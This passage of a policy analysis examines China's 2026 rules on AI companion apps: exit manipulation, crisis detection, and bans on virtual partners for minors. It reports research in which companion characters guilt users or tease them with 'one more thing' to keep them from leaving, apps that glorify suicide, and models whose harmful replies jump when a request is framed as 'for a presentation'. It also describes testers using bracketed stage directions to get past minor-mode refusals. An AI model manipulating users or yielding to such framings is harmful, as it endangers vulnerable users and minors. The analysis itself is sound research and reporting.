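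Heavy play meant more than four hours a day on six days a week. The share of profiles playing that much rose from 0.77% to 0.88%. The odds rose by a factor of 1.14, well below the factor of 2 that the researchers had set in advance as the threshold for practical importance. Several other countries saw similar or larger increases over the same weeks, so the rule probably didn't cause the rise. Heavy play also didn't fall after the government tightened the limits in 2021.

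This null result is weaker evidence against the policy than the size of the dataset suggests. The data didn't include players' ages, and Tencent had reported that minors accounted for only 6.4% of playing time on its games. If minors were also 6.4% of heavy players and all of them had stopped playing heavily, the overall share of heavy players would have fallen only from 0.77% to about 0.72%. Normal variation in adult play could easily hide a change that small. Zendle and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but still think the most plausible explanation is that the policy was ineffective. They suggest that children may have borrowed adults' accounts, or that small game companies may not have complied.

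Later studies that looked at minors directly found that they played less. Zhou, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *High compliance and reduced online gaming time among Chinese adolescents*, surveyed 2,715 young people with an average age of just under 11. Reported gaming fell from 60.12 to 43.52 minutes a day after the 2021 rule, and 93.6% of participants complied. That compliance rate is hard to reconcile with the average playing time, which is about five hours a week, when the rule allows three hours of online play in a week without public holidays. Offline games, which the survey may have included, could account for the difference.

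Xiao (2025), in *Mainland China's 2021 restrictions on under-18s' video game time*, criticised the team's earlier work for leaving out the 2019 limits. Because those limits were already in place, the before-and-after comparison can at most show the effect of tightening a limit, not of introducing one.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of online game policy on smartphone game play time*, followed 459 rural adolescents for a year from September 2021. Weekly play fell from 3.52 to 2.63 hours among those who scored high on an addiction questionnaire, and from 2.71 to 2.36 hours among the rest. The study had no comparison group outside the policy, and people selected for unusually high scores tend to score lower the next time anyway.

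The better evidence comes from *Restricting Video Games in China* (Wang, 2026), which compared changes over time between groups in a nationally representative survey. The 2021 limits sharply reduced minors' gaming and overall internet use, though compliance was incomplete. Wang detected no short-term improvement in academic performance and no clear increase in study time. In a separate analysis of mobile app data, Wang found that young people partly replaced gaming with social media and e-books.

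Strict limits on minors therefore probably reduce the activity they target, but the benefits depend on what minors do instead. None of these studies tested a reminder that an adult can dismiss. Such a reminder is unlikely to have a larger effect than a lockout, but it might still help someone who has simply lost track of time.

### "Before you go"

Article 19 has firmer support because companion apps try to keep people from leaving. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first checked whether users say goodbye to chatbots. Across three sets of conversations, 11.5% to 23.2% contained a farewell, and longer conversations were more likely to contain one. A goodbye therefore gives the software a clear signal that the user is about to leave.

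The researchers then had a language model chat with characters on six popular apps and say goodbye after four exchanges, 200 times on each app. On five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of the replies used emotional manipulation. Some characters complained that the user was leaving too soon or implied that they would suffer alone. Others hinted at something the user would miss, demanded an answer, ignored the goodbye, or described physically holding the user back. The sixth app, a wellness service called Flourish, produced no such replies, so companion apps can evidently work without them.

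Talkie, Xingye's overseas version, had one of the highest rates, at 57%. The two apps may have different characters and settings, so this figure may not apply to Xingye in China.

The researchers tested the tactics by having 1,161 American adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Participants could leave or continue for up to ten more minutes. On average, those who got a polite farewell sent 0.23 more messages and stayed another 16 seconds, while those who read "before you go, I want to say one more thing" sent 3.60 more messages and stayed another 98 seconds. The four other manipulative replies also prolonged the conversation, but by less.

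The hint of something more to say kept people talking by making them curious, while anger helped explain why people sent more messages after any of the manipulative replies. Enjoyment didn't explain why they stayed. When the researchers read 250 of the prolonged conversations, they found that about three quarters of the participants had repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were polite about it, even to a character that had described grabbing them by the arm. In a second experiment, the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so it doesn't need an established attachment.

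The gain was still only 82 seconds on average, in a single paid session. It would matter more if the same thing happened every night, but the experiments didn't follow anyone for that long.

Companies have little commercial reason to give up the curiosity hook, the most effective of these replies. In a further experiment, 1,137 people judged a conversation that ended with one of the replies. Needy or physically controlling replies made them much more likely to say they would stop using the app or warn others about it. The curiosity hook had no such effect compared with a neutral goodbye, although people recognised it as more manipulative.

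Article 19 can apply to this tactic without the proof of harm that Article 8(6) requires. The paid secrets on Xingye exploit a similar curiosity, but they appear mid-conversation, where Article 19 doesn't apply. Its scope also depends on whether a regulator accepts "I'm going to head off now" as a request to leave. If only the exit button counts, a provider could comply by stopping the service whenever a user presses it, while still letting its characters plead with users who say goodbye first.

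The wording supports the broader reading, since it covers voice and typed keywords and mentions continued interaction as a way of obstructing an exit. An inspector could repeat the test on Chinese apps by sending each one 200 ordinary goodbyes and counting the replies meant to keep the user talking. A character that answered "Already?" and then let the conversation end would be a borderline case, but one that answered "Wait, there's something I haven't told you" would clearly be obstructing the exit.

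## Users in crisis

Article 13 of the Measures requires providers to recognise users who are in danger and, in the most serious cases, to contact someone who knows them. This is the most intrusive duty in the Measures because providers have to monitor private conversations to know when to make contact, and users can't undo that contact the way they can ignore a pop-up about the time.

### What the provider has to do

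A provider's duties depend on how serious the danger is. If the provider discovers that a user has developed extreme emotions, its service must promptly offer soothing words and encourage the user to seek help. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Rolls Out Interim Regulations on AI Human-Like Interaction Services*, the provider must also intervene with practical help and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact if the user "clearly expresses an intention" to commit suicide or self-harm, or if the user faces or has already suffered a major property loss.

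A student who says a failed exam has ruined her life should therefore get comfort and a suggestion to talk to someone. If she says she will end her life tonight, the provider has to contact the person she named when she registered.

Many users will fall between these two examples. A man may often wish he wouldn't wake up but have no plan to act on it. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) puts suicidal thoughts and planning at separate levels of its risk scale, because clinical theories treat the move from one to the other as needing a different response. Geopolitechs' wording fits planning better, so this man would probably get soothing words but no phone call. シティユーワ法律事務所's Japanese translation only requires the danger to be "clearly shown", which could include signs other than his own statement.

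The duty to contact someone about a user's financial losses makes most sense for fraud. If an elderly man tells his AI companion that he is about to send his savings to a stranger, a call to his daughter could stop him. But Article 13 doesn't define a "major" loss and also covers money that is already gone. If a man tells his companion that he has gambled away 300,000 yuan, and his wife is his emergency contact, the provider would have to contact her even if he is in no physical danger.

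Article 8(2) bars providers from generating content that encourages, glorifies or hints at self-harm or suicide. It also bars verbal abuse that harms a user's dignity and mental health. These bans apply whether or not the provider knows that the user is in crisis. The article also mentions damage to the user's physical health, but the translations leave unclear whether a regulator has to prove that damage or whether the phrase only describes the kind of content banned.

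### Whom to call

Article 12 requires providers to have users register and supply necessary information, such as their age, guardian or emergency contact, so that providers can reach someone in a crisis. The draft, according to Huanqiu's copy, required these contact details at registration only for minors and older users.

When a reporter for the People's Daily Overseas Edition tried several services in August 2026, EVE and MoMood required users who said they were over 18 to enter their name, identity number and an emergency contact's phone number.

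Article 12 doesn't require the provider to check that the number works or that its owner has agreed to be the contact, so a user can enter an old colleague's number or his own second number. The duty matters most for isolated people, who may have nobody to name. An app could let them choose a crisis service, but the Measures mention only guardians and emergency contacts.

### The human takeover that the CAC dropped

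The draft would have required a staff member to join the conversation when a user explicitly raised suicide or self-harm. The final text removes this requirement and some of the instructions on how to reply.

| Matter | Draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Assess users' emotions and dependence | Identify the safety risks users face |
| Signs of serious risk | Prepared replies that soothe, encourage the user to seek help and offer professional assistance | Soothing content and encouragement to seek help |
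| Stated intention of suicide or self-harm | A human takes over, and the provider contacts a guardian or emergency contact | The provider gives practical help and contacts a guardian or emergency contact |
| Major property loss | Prepared replies and professional assistance, plus a call to the emergency contact for older users | Practical help and a call to the guardian or emergency contact, whatever the user's age |

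Singer and Sheehan report that the legal scholar Jeremy Daum objected to the takeover because a stranger suddenly joining a sensitive conversation that the user thought was private could make the crisis worse. This seems right for many users, since someone who confides in a machine to avoid embarrassment may close the app when a person appears. Callers to crisis hotlines also talk to strangers, but they have chosen to do so. The final text allows providers to give users the same choice by asking whether they want to talk to a person now.

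Daum's argument also applies to the call the CAC kept. A user's sister may be more welcome than a stranger, but she will also learn something the user had chosen not to tell her.

Dropping the takeover requirement made compliance much cheaper, since providers no longer need staff ready to step into conversations at any hour. It is harder to defend removing the reference to professional assistance, because giving someone a hotline number costs almost nothing. The final text's "corresponding assistance" could include a hotline, but providers can decide whether to offer one.

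Another change may protect users in crisis. Article 23 of the draft told providers to restrict or end the service for a user who presented a major safety hazard, and to report it to the authorities. A cautious company might have applied this to a suicidal user and cut them off mid-conversation. The equivalent article in the final text deals with risks in the service instead.

### How a detection system would work

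The Measures don't prescribe a technical design, but a provider would probably need five parts:

1. A classifier reads each message, together with some of the earlier conversation, and gives it a risk score.
2. Two thresholds sort the scores. A score above the lower one leads to a soothing reply, while a score above the higher one starts an emergency response.
3. The service gives the model a protocol for the conversation or replaces its answer with a prepared reply.
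4. A trained reviewer reads the relevant passage and decides whether the danger is real.
5. A member of staff contacts the guardian or emergency contact and records what happened.

Replies to users in crisis need care because ordinary safety training can make a model refuse to engage. *Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, 2026) tested how eight language models responded when users disclosed suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Its analysis of the models' internal workings suggests that they may refuse these users through the same mechanism they use to refuse harmful requests, so a user who discloses suicidal thoughts may get much the same answer as someone who asks for help with causing harm.

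Telling the models that the user was suicidal made them engage more, but it did not reliably make their replies safer and may sometimes have made them riskier. Suppressing refusal directly had similar results. A protocol written by clinicians reduced both refusals and risk. A classifier that only passes a warning to the model is therefore not enough, and a provider also needs clinicians to help write the protocol for how the model responds.

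### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate classifier produces many false alarms when few users are in danger. Suppose an app has 1,000,000 users, of whom 0.15%, or 1,500 people, are in real danger in a given month. If its classifier has a sensitivity of 90%, it flags 1,350 of them and misses 150. If its specificity is 99%, it also wrongly flags 1% of the other 998,500 users, or 9,985 people. Of its 11,335 alarms, only 1,350, or about one in eight, are correct.

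These rates are invented, but *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) reports real ones for Ash, an American mental health chatbot. Clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations and found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six. A language model used to audit finished conversations flagged all six, along with five of the other 594, so six of its 11 alarms were correct.

The table scales both sets of rates to a million cases. The last column combines Ash's measured accuracy with the invented share of people in danger.

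| Per million | Invented rates | Rates measured on Ash | Ash's accuracy, 0.15% in danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real cases | 1,500 | 10,000 | 1,500 |
| Real cases found | 1,350 | 10,000 | 1,500 |
| False alarms | 9,985 | About 8,300 | About 8,400 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 12% | 55% | 15% |

Most of the improvement in the middle column comes from the higher share of real cases. People use Ash to talk about their mental health, and the clinicians counted any suicidal thoughts or self-harm, a much wider category than immediate danger. They also counted conversations rather than users. A Chinese companion app that has to find only users who clearly intend to act would probably be closer to the last column.

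The perfect detection rate is based on only six cases. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 54% to 100%, and at 54% the system would miss more than 4,500 of the 10,000 real cases. Four of the six researchers work for Ash's maker, Slingshot AI, although clinicians labelled the 600 conversations blind.

Lowering the threshold can catch more missed cases, but it also raises more false alarms. In a larger audit, the language model checked each of 10,000 conversations four times. It flagged 258 of them at least three times and another 318 only once or twice. Including those 318 more than doubled the number of alarms, but clinicians found no case among them where Ash had failed to offer crisis help to someone who needed it.

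Human review would help most before anyone makes a phone call. In the invented example, suppose reviewers confirm 95% of the true alarms and reject 95% of the false ones. They would then approve about 1,280 justified calls and 500 mistaken ones, so 72% of calls would be right. At ten minutes per review, the 11,335 alarms would take about 1,890 hours a month, or roughly 12 full-time staff. A large company could afford that, but a small developer might be tempted to let the software place the calls without review, which would needlessly alarm about seven in eight of the families it contacted.

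### How chatbots treat suicidal users

Liao and colleagues have the most direct evidence on companion apps. They used a language model to play six people, from a teenage girl to an elderly person, who were thinking about suicide or planning it. The simulated users held 960 conversations of 20 turns each with Character.AI, Replika and four general assistants. The researchers used another model to count harmful behaviour in the replies, such as playing down the danger, taking the place of professional care or glorifying suicide.

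The companion apps averaged 15.1 instances per conversation, compared with 5.0 for the general assistants. They were also much more likely to glorify suicide, give harmful instructions or move the user closer to acting when the user was already planning suicide. Article 8(2) bans encouragement and glorification, though it wouldn't cover every fault on the list.

Product type doesn't explain everything, because general assistants also differed widely. Grok 4.3 averaged 12.0 instances, compared with 2.1 for GPT-5.5 and 1.4 for Claude Sonnet 5. One weakness is that GPT-5.4, which comes from the same company as GPT-5.5, scored the conversations. Six experts approved the definitions of harmful behaviour, but they did so separately from that scoring. Modest scoring errors could explain small differences between products, but not the gap between 15.1 and 1.4.

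Liao and colleagues tested no Chinese apps, but Stamatis and colleagues tested two Chinese models, DeepSeek V3 and Moonshot's Kimi K2. They sent the models risky questions about suicide and self-harm, then repeated the questions, adding the excuse "This is for a presentation".

| Model | Harmful replies, plain question | Harmful replies, with the excuse |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 12.5% | 29.6% |
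| Kimi K2 | 12.7% | 58.1% |
| GPT-5 | 12.0% | 13.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 29.0% | 23.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.2% | 10.5% |
| Ash | 0.4% | 10.0% |

The Chinese models did about as well as GPT-5 on the plain questions, but much worse when the request came with a flimsy excuse. Every model responded properly nearly all the time on two easier tests, one with openly dangerous requests and the other with repeated attempts to extract suicide methods. Stamatis and colleagues tested the models without the safeguards that a finished app might add, so the results don't show how a Chinese companion app would respond to a suicidal user. Both Chinese models also predate the Measures.

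Thorbecke (2025), in *The AI Suicide Problem Knows No Borders*, wrote that early tests of Chinese chatbots were fairly encouraging, but thought it just as likely that suicide cases like those in the US would never come to light in China's tightly controlled media.

Chinese researchers have at least produced material for better tests. *Exploring Safety Alignment Evaluation of LLMs in Chinese Mental Health Dialogues* (2025) provides 608 real statements from online discussions, covering suicidal thoughts, self-harm and existential distress, and uses a language model to score replies against safety criteria written by experts. TC260 could base a test for AI companions on this work, though it would have to add long conversations with a character.

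### Detecting danger and protecting privacy

Article 13 requires providers to protect users' privacy and personal information while identifying risks, but doesn't explain how to do both. In the invented example, the software has to scan the conversations of 998,500 people in no danger to look for the 1,500 who are at risk. Reviewers then read intimate passages written by 9,985 people the software flagged by mistake.

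Collecting less information would protect users in crisis but make crises harder to detect. One Ash user had made up a code in which shapes stood for self-harm and suicidal thoughts, and colours showed how close the user was to acting. When the user later mentioned only the shapes and colours, Ash's safety classifier didn't flag the messages. To interpret them, a system would have to store the code, and with it a record of the user's suicidal thoughts.

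However, a chatbot can also detect crises that its classifier misses. Across 20,000 conversations, Ash's classifier missed 80 in which clinicians confirmed suicidal thoughts or self-harm, but the chatbot had offered crisis help in 77 of them. A model that responds well to distress protects users without sending their words to a reviewer, so improving the model is the better choice for both privacy and safety.

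Automated scanning seems justified if the provider uses the results only to keep users safe. Article 13 doesn't set this limit, although general privacy law restricts the reuse of personal information. The limit matters because the same results could help a provider identify desperate users who might pay to read a character's secret. Reviewers should see only the passage that raised the alarm, and the provider should delete false alarms quickly.

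The provider can also call a relative without revealing everything the user said. Article 16 forbids providers to give interaction data to third parties unless a law provides otherwise or the user has expressly agreed. Article 13 requires providers to contact a relative but not to hand over the chat, so the safest approach is to say only that the user may be in danger and needs someone now.

Dong and Wang argue that age alone is too simple a test of who needs special protection, and that the rules should also consider users' mental condition. A 35-year-old with severe depression would benefit, because the Measures offer him little extra protection until he is in crisis. But the provider would first have to learn about his depression, which raises the same privacy problem as the risk assessments Dong and Wang propose.

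### Hard cases

A user and her AI companion are writing a tragedy in which a disgraced poet decides to die. Article 8(2) has no exception for fiction, and its ban on "glorifying" suicide could cover many classic love stories. A sensible regulator would ask whether the character is describing his own despair or inviting the user to share it. The fictional setting is no defence if he asks the user to die with him.

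Article 13 depends on the user's own intention, so the poet's speech shouldn't lead to a phone call. But the provider can't ignore everything said in a story. The presentation excuse made Kimi K2 more than four times as likely to give a harmful reply, and a fictional frame could have the same effect. If the poet starts to have the same job, street and quarrel with her father as the user, the app should pause the story and ask the user whether she is talking about herself.

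A woman might name her husband as her emergency contact when she registers, then later tell her AI companion that he beats her and that she wants to kill herself. Article 13 requires the provider to contact him and makes no exception for abuse. The call could put her in greater danger, since he would learn that she had been confiding in someone.

The duty exists to protect the user's life, so a regulator should accept a provider's decision to contact someone other than the designated contact. But that provider has departed from the text of the rules, and it faces higher fines if a violation endangers life and harm results. It would help to let users name two contacts and change them easily, and to require a human reviewer to check whether the user has described the contact as a threat. The need for that check is a strong reason not to let software place the call. A child whose abuser is a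 parent has even less protection, because the provider is supposed to contact the child's guardian.

A user might thank his AI companion for everything and say goodbye forever. If this counts as a request to leave, a character that begs him to stay might breach Article 19. The provider can comply with both articles by ending the character's part in the conversation, showing him on the exit screen how to get help, and sending the exchange for urgent review.

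Suppose a 30-year-old man tells his AI companion that he plans to kill himself on Friday and asks it not to tell his sister, who is his emergency contact. Article 13 doesn't let him refuse to have her contacted. China's Personal Information Protection Law also allows companies to process personal information without consent when necessary to protect someone's life in an emergency. Human counsellors commonly break confidentiality in similar circumstances, and the case for calling his sister is strong because he has a plan and a date.

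If he survives and uses the app again, he may decide never to mention suicide to it, and other users who hear his story may do the same. The duty would then produce fewer alarms without making anyone safer. A provider can reduce this risk by explaining at registration exactly when it will call, reserving calls for stated plans, and telling the user before it contacts anyone. It could also ask him whom he would prefer it to call, since he may object to his sister but accept a friend.

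## Virtual partners and relatives, minors and older users

The Measures allow adults to have virtual partners, but Article 14 prohibits providers from offering anyone under 18 virtual partners, virtual relatives or similar intimate relationships. This is the only kind of relationship that the Measures ban outright. If a 15-year-old's account includes a virtual boyfriend, a regulator doesn't have to show that she became dependent on it or lost friends.

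The draft relied on a guardian's consent, but under the final text a guardian can't consent to an intimate role. The ban therefore probably covers the "emotional stand-in" that CCTV's reporters found parents making for their small children, since an AI copy of a child's mother is a virtual relative even if the mother sets it up herself.

### The rules for each age group

The table follows シティユーワ法律事務所's Japanese translation of the final text.

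| User | Virtual partner or relative | Other companion characters | Extra rules on personal information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 14 | Banned | Allowed in minor mode, with a guardian's consent | Guardian's consent and compliance audits |
| 14 to 17 | Banned | Allowed in minor mode | Compliance audits |
| Adult | Allowed | Allowed | None |
| Older adult | Allowed, with guidance and risk warnings | Allowed, with guidance and risk warnings | None |

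Minor mode must include settings for time limits and regular reminders of real life. Guardians must be able to receive risk alerts, see an overview of the child's use, block particular characters and limit spending. From the overview, the parents of a 16-year-old can learn that she talked to a character for an hour, but Article 14 doesn't require the provider to show them what she said.

Article 17 requires providers to get a guardian's consent before processing the personal information of a child under 14. Providers must also audit how they handle all minors' information, either themselves or through a specialist firm.

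Article 8(4) restricts what any AI character may say to a minor. According to China Daily's *New rules on AI set to protect minors* (2026), providers may not generate content that could encourage unsafe behaviour, trigger extreme emotional responses or promote harmful habits. Because "could" sets a low threshold, a pirate character that dares a ten-year-old to climb onto the roof breaches the clause even if the child stays on the ground. The ban on content that could trigger extreme emotional responses is also awkward for storytellers, because the death of a well-loved character can leave a child inconsolable.

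Article 8(4) and the ban on intimate roles have no exception for a provider that doesn't know the user is a minor. But Article 14 requires only "effective measures" to identify minors, so a regulator would probably be more lenient with a company if a teenager had got past its reasonable age check.

### Why the ban covers the role itself

Jin Yu (2026), in the People's Daily commentary *严禁向未成年人提供虚拟亲密关系服务*, argues that a virtual partner who grants every wish keeps minors in a comfort zone, where they lose study time and social skills and don't learn how to cope with later emotional setbacks. Jin adds that some of these apps contain pornography or violence, or steal private information. Other rules already address pornography, violence and data theft, so the case for banning virtual partners for minors depends on the first argument.

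That argument is plausible, but the commentary offers no evidence for it, and the national survey of pupils measured what children prefer rather than how companions affect them. Wang Zhechen, a Fudan University psychologist quoted in Beijing Review, says children and older adults become attached more easily because AI is always available, patient and compliant. AI has those same qualities for a 35-year-old, so the argument also depends on children being less able to resist them, which is easier to believe of a nine-year-old than of a 17-year-old.

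A 17-year-old can't have a virtual girlfriend, though he can lawfully have a real one and read romance novels. A fixed age limit will always produce results like this, but it means providers don't have to judge each teenager's maturity, which would require collecting far more information about each user.

### An older sister, a pet, a study partner and a hero

Article 14 doesn't define a virtual relative or an intimate relationship. On 14 July 2026, the day before the Measures took effect, Southern Metropolis Daily's *AI拟人化新规前夜* (2026) reported how ten companion apps handled such roles in their minor modes. The results show how companies were interpreting these terms.

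An older-sister character is difficult to classify because Chinese speakers often call an unrelated young woman "older sister". A character called Sister Lin who gives advice about exams is a mentor with a friendly title. If she says she and the user grew up in the same house and family comes before friends, she is a virtual relative. The apps accepted sibling roles much more readily than parental ones. Yuni Neko and Youguang both refused to be the tester's mother or father but immediately agreed to be a brother or sister, as did Zhumengdao, PinkTalk and talkmaker. The ban on virtual relatives gives no reason to treat siblings differently from parents.

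A character presented as a relative can also be a romantic partner. In July, Beijing Daily reporters looked at companion apps and found many characters under romance tags who were described as an "older brother", "guardian" or "family member". Some had tens of thousands of users.

A ten-year-old may have a virtual talking puppy with a guardian's consent, because a puppy is neither a partner nor a relative. Article 8(5) still applies, so the puppy shouldn't say it will be all alone whenever the child goes out to play. The phrase "similar intimate relationships" could conceivably cover a pet or a best friend, but companies evidently don't read it that way. Xingye's minor mode, for example, invites users to befriend a top student in a library.

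In August, reporters for Beijing News's *AI陪伴新规满月* (2026) opened a storyline about a "genius inventor" in one app's minor mode and spoke to a female character as her lover. The character resisted a little, then acted coy and called the reporter "husband". Nothing in the character's title suggests romance, but the provider is responsible for the relationship the software actually offers. This holds even if the user started the romance, because neither a minor nor her parents can consent to her having a virtual partner.

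To comply, a provider also has to check the relationship against the user's age as the story develops, because refusing once isn't enough. Some of the ten apps in the July test turned down a request for a boyfriend because the user was too young. The testers then typed a stage direction in brackets saying that time had passed and the two had fallen for each other. Several apps accepted this as part of the story and continued the romance. None of the ten stopped a storyline because the user had earlier said they were a minor.

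Talkmaker's minor mode offered fictional heroes, including the Monkey King, Ultraman Zero and the dragon prince Ao Bing. These characters are unobjectionable when they recount their battles. But when a tester declared love to Ao Bing, the reply described the tips of his ears turning red and his struggle to stay calm. Even though the character didn't agree to anything, a reply like that encourages a child to try again.

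Article 14 is harder to apply to family roles inside a story. If a boy plays the son of a king who sends him on a quest, a strict reading would make the king a virtual relative. A more sensible test would be whether the character acts as a parent in the child's own life. A character called 007 on Maoxiang clearly did. After agreeing to be the tester's father, it said the tester should from then on share private thoughts only with it.

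### What reporters found in the apps

Southern Metropolis Daily had begun testing companion apps in late April. On EchoMe, Zhumengdao and Miaowu Xiaoshouji, its reporters found youth modes that users could skip with one tap, preset characters with bared breasts, and conversations full of sexual innuendo. When told that the user was in middle school, one character replied that it was never too early to fall in love.

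The apps changed after the story appeared and local regulators intervened. EchoMe left the app stores and had not returned by 21 July. Its operator said the next version would send users under 18 to a youth mode and require adults to verify their identity. Zhumengdao also announced identity checks for adults. Another app, MoMood, shut down for repairs on 21 May. By 14 July it was asking minors for a guardian's details and offering them only English practice and help with their emotions.

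All ten apps in the test had a minor mode, but only Zhumengdao and Talkmaker checked anyone's identity. Talkmaker did so at registration, and Zhumengdao did so only after the tester wrote "I'm a 12-year-old pupil". Pengpeng let people start a romance without creating an account. No app completely blocked intimate role-play with minors. These weren't yet breaches of Article 14, but the companies had had the final text for three months.

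When the newspaper's reporters returned to Miaowu Xiaoshouji on 15 July, the app had added identity checks, but its public characters still included women in lace underwear, a 16-year-old girl and a storyline about dating one's younger sister. Identity checks don't address the last two. Article 14 depends on the user's age, so to act against a sexualised 16-year-old character on an adult's phone, a regulator would have to treat it as obscene content under Article 8(1).

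A Beijing News reporter tried eight apps a month after the Measures took effect. Six showed a pop-up about minor mode that led straight to the adult version when the reporter tapped "I understand". The other two asked for a name and identity number but didn't check the user's face. Some apps didn't let users enter an age below 18, so they treated everyone as an adult.

These tests show that a curious teenager could still get in. They were small, the testers were persistent adults, and the newspapers chose different sets of apps, so the results don't establish whether compliance improved over the summer.

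The minor modes became much stricter. Beijing Daily's *“AI陪伴”新规落地* (2026) found that Xingye locked minors out from 22:00 to 06:00, although Article 14 sets no hours. Zhumengdao limited them to 40 minutes a day, with a reminder to rest every 15 minutes, and capped their spending at 50 yuan (about $7) per payment and 200 yuan a month. It also divided minors into three age bands. Users aged 9 to 15 could choose from only a few characters, such as a farming simulator, a Tang dynasty life simulator and one that gives compliments.

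The compliment simulator was a poor choice for a list meant to protect children. In the ten-app test, it had hesitated when the tester asked it to be their partner, then agreed and demanded that the tester tell everyone the next day. Limiting children to a few harmless-sounding characters protects them only if someone has tested what those characters will say.

Maoxiang's minor mode was more restrictive. It displayed an English tutor and a physics teacher, but neither would open. This prevents virtual romance, but it also gives a 15-year-old who wants to practise English a reason to claim to be 18.

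Spending limits have no effect outside the mode that applies them. Even within one mode for minors in the Beijing News test, the inventor storyline offered the reporter paid extras three times in 11 exchanges, including a look at a card in the character's "secret space" for about 3.5 yuan.

### Proving age without collecting more data

Zhou Qi, a pupil in her last year of middle school, told Beijing News that she had four accounts on one companion app, one as a minor and three as an adult. She had used the identity numbers of her father, mother and sister for the adult accounts. She talked to her characters for two or three hours a day in term time and at least five in the holidays, and said she had become emotionally dependent on them. Her parents didn't know. Minor mode's controls are designed for guardians who know which app their child uses, so they didn't help her parents.

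Each way of checking age requires different information from the user.

| Check | What the provider learns | How a minor can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| The user states an age | A claimed age | By lying |
| Name and identity number | Legal identity | By borrowing a relative's number |
| Identity number and face scan | Legal identity and biometric data | By asking an adult to do the scan |
| Software guesses from conversations | Clues to age in private messages | By avoiding the subject |

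A face scan would probably have stopped Zhou Qi from opening her adult accounts, but every adult on the app would need one too. They would be giving their face scans and legal names to a company that also stores their conversations with a virtual lover. Article 14 requires providers to protect privacy when identifying minors, but it doesn't specify how much data they may collect.

Estimating age from conversations avoids the need for identity documents but requires reading users' messages. Maoxiang showed a warning about minors to a user who had mentioned getting taller, and another to a Beijing Daily reporter who claimed to be 13. Both could close the warning and continue chatting. A provider that suspects a user is 13 should at least ask for proof of age, as Zhumengdao did. Switching the reporter's account to minor mode immediately would have been premature, because the claim might have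 been a line in a story.

Age estimation will also misclassify some adults as minors. Suppose an app has a million users, 100,000 of them minors, and its software flags 80% of the minors and 5% of the adults. It would move 80,000 minors and 45,000 adults to minor mode, so 36% of the people moved would be adults, while 20,000 minors would stay in the adult version. Article 14 gives people a channel to contest the decision, but the obvious way to prove their age is to submit an identity document. A system meant to avoid collecting identities could therefore end up collecting them from as many as 45,000 adults.

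Zhang Shule, the entertainment industry analyst, suggested to Beijing Daily that providers look for accounts that are busiest after school and during school holidays, and occasionally ask the users of doubtful accounts for a face scan. This would limit the number of scans, but it could also flag teachers and university students, who keep similar hours.

The present arrangement also gives minors a reason to lie about their age. A 15-year-old who gives her real age on Xingye has to supply her guardian's name, identity number and phone number, and gets a few study characters in return. Beijing Daily found that a new user who ignored minor mode could start without an immediate identity check. Minors who give their real age can also lose existing companions. One told the newspaper that after they chose "under 18", the characters they had talked to for a long time disappeared from their page. Beijing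 News's *告别“赛博恋人”？* (2026) reports a complaint from a self-described minor who had paid for a custom companion before the app restricted all its romantic characters without notice.

A better approach would be to give every new user a version without virtual partners or relatives, and ask for proof of age only when someone wants to unlock them. A woman who uses the app to talk about gardening would never have to show her identity card. For users who want a virtual partner, a separate identity service could confirm that they are over 18 without telling the provider who they are. A girl could still borrow her mother's identity, but both steps would reduce the data that providers collect.

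### Older people and imitation relatives

To protect older users, the draft banned services that imitated their relatives. The final text drops this ban and instead bans services from offering minors virtual relatives, such as a virtual grandfather.

Article 15 instead requires providers to guide older people towards healthy use, warn them conspicuously about safety risks, and respond promptly when they ask questions or need help. It sets no minimum age, though Chinese law on the elderly generally uses 60. Article 6 encourages companies to expand companionship for older people. 段, 王 and colleagues call this combination "encourage plus constrain". They add that the Measures strictly forbid using human-like features to entice older people, but Article 15 contains no such ban. Older users have to rely on the rules against dependence and manipulation that apply to everyone.

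There was a reasonable case for the draft's ban. An old man who is used to hearing his son's voice from an app may be less suspicious when a criminal copies that voice and asks for money. Chen Bing, a law professor at Nankai University, warns in the Yicai article *构建良性治理生态* (2026) that virtual humans could become a new and well-hidden tool for defrauding older people. But criminals would have ignored the ban, so it would mainly have stopped arrangements that the older person knew about, such as a son working abroad who makes a copy of himself to chat with his mother.

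That arrangement is much more troubling if the mother has dementia. If she believes her son is calling every night, she may forget a warning given at the start of the conversation before it ends. She may also stop asking when he will really call, and he may feel less need to call. The final text leaves this to the family. A narrow rule would be more useful than the draft's general ban. It would forbid a character that imitates a relative from asking for money, recommending a purchase or claiming to be the real person.

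Older people can get companionship from an AI that doesn't imitate a relative. Chen Xiulan, the retired teacher with the smart speaker, gets it from an ordinary assistant. She told Beijing Review that her children had their own lives and couldn't always be with her. She liked that the AI never grew impatient when she forgot an answer and asked again.

### Replicas of the dead

Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026) reports that some Chinese users have recreated dead relatives by giving an AI companion the person's voice and personality. The Measures have no special rule for these replicas, so an adult may use one on the same terms as any other companion. Users who made a replica on one of the general assistants that withdrew custom companions in July would have lost access to it.

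Children may not use virtual relatives. If a 13-year-old girl has lost her mother, a replica of the mother counts as a virtual relative, and neither her father nor a grief counsellor can authorise it. The ban may well be right for most bereaved children, who could find it harder to accept a death if they can still talk to a replica of the person who died. But nobody designed it with bereaved children in mind, and it prevents a counsellor from using a replica even for one supervised farewell.

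The Measures also don't settle who may make a replica of another person. The CAC addressed this in separate draft rules on digital virtual humans, which it published on 3 April 2026 and opened for comment until 6 May. Chen defines digital virtual humans as virtual figures that simulate a human appearance and have features such as a voice, behaviour, a personality or the ability to interact. A replica of a dead father with a moving face would therefore come under both sets of rules, while one that only sends text messages would come under the Measures alone.

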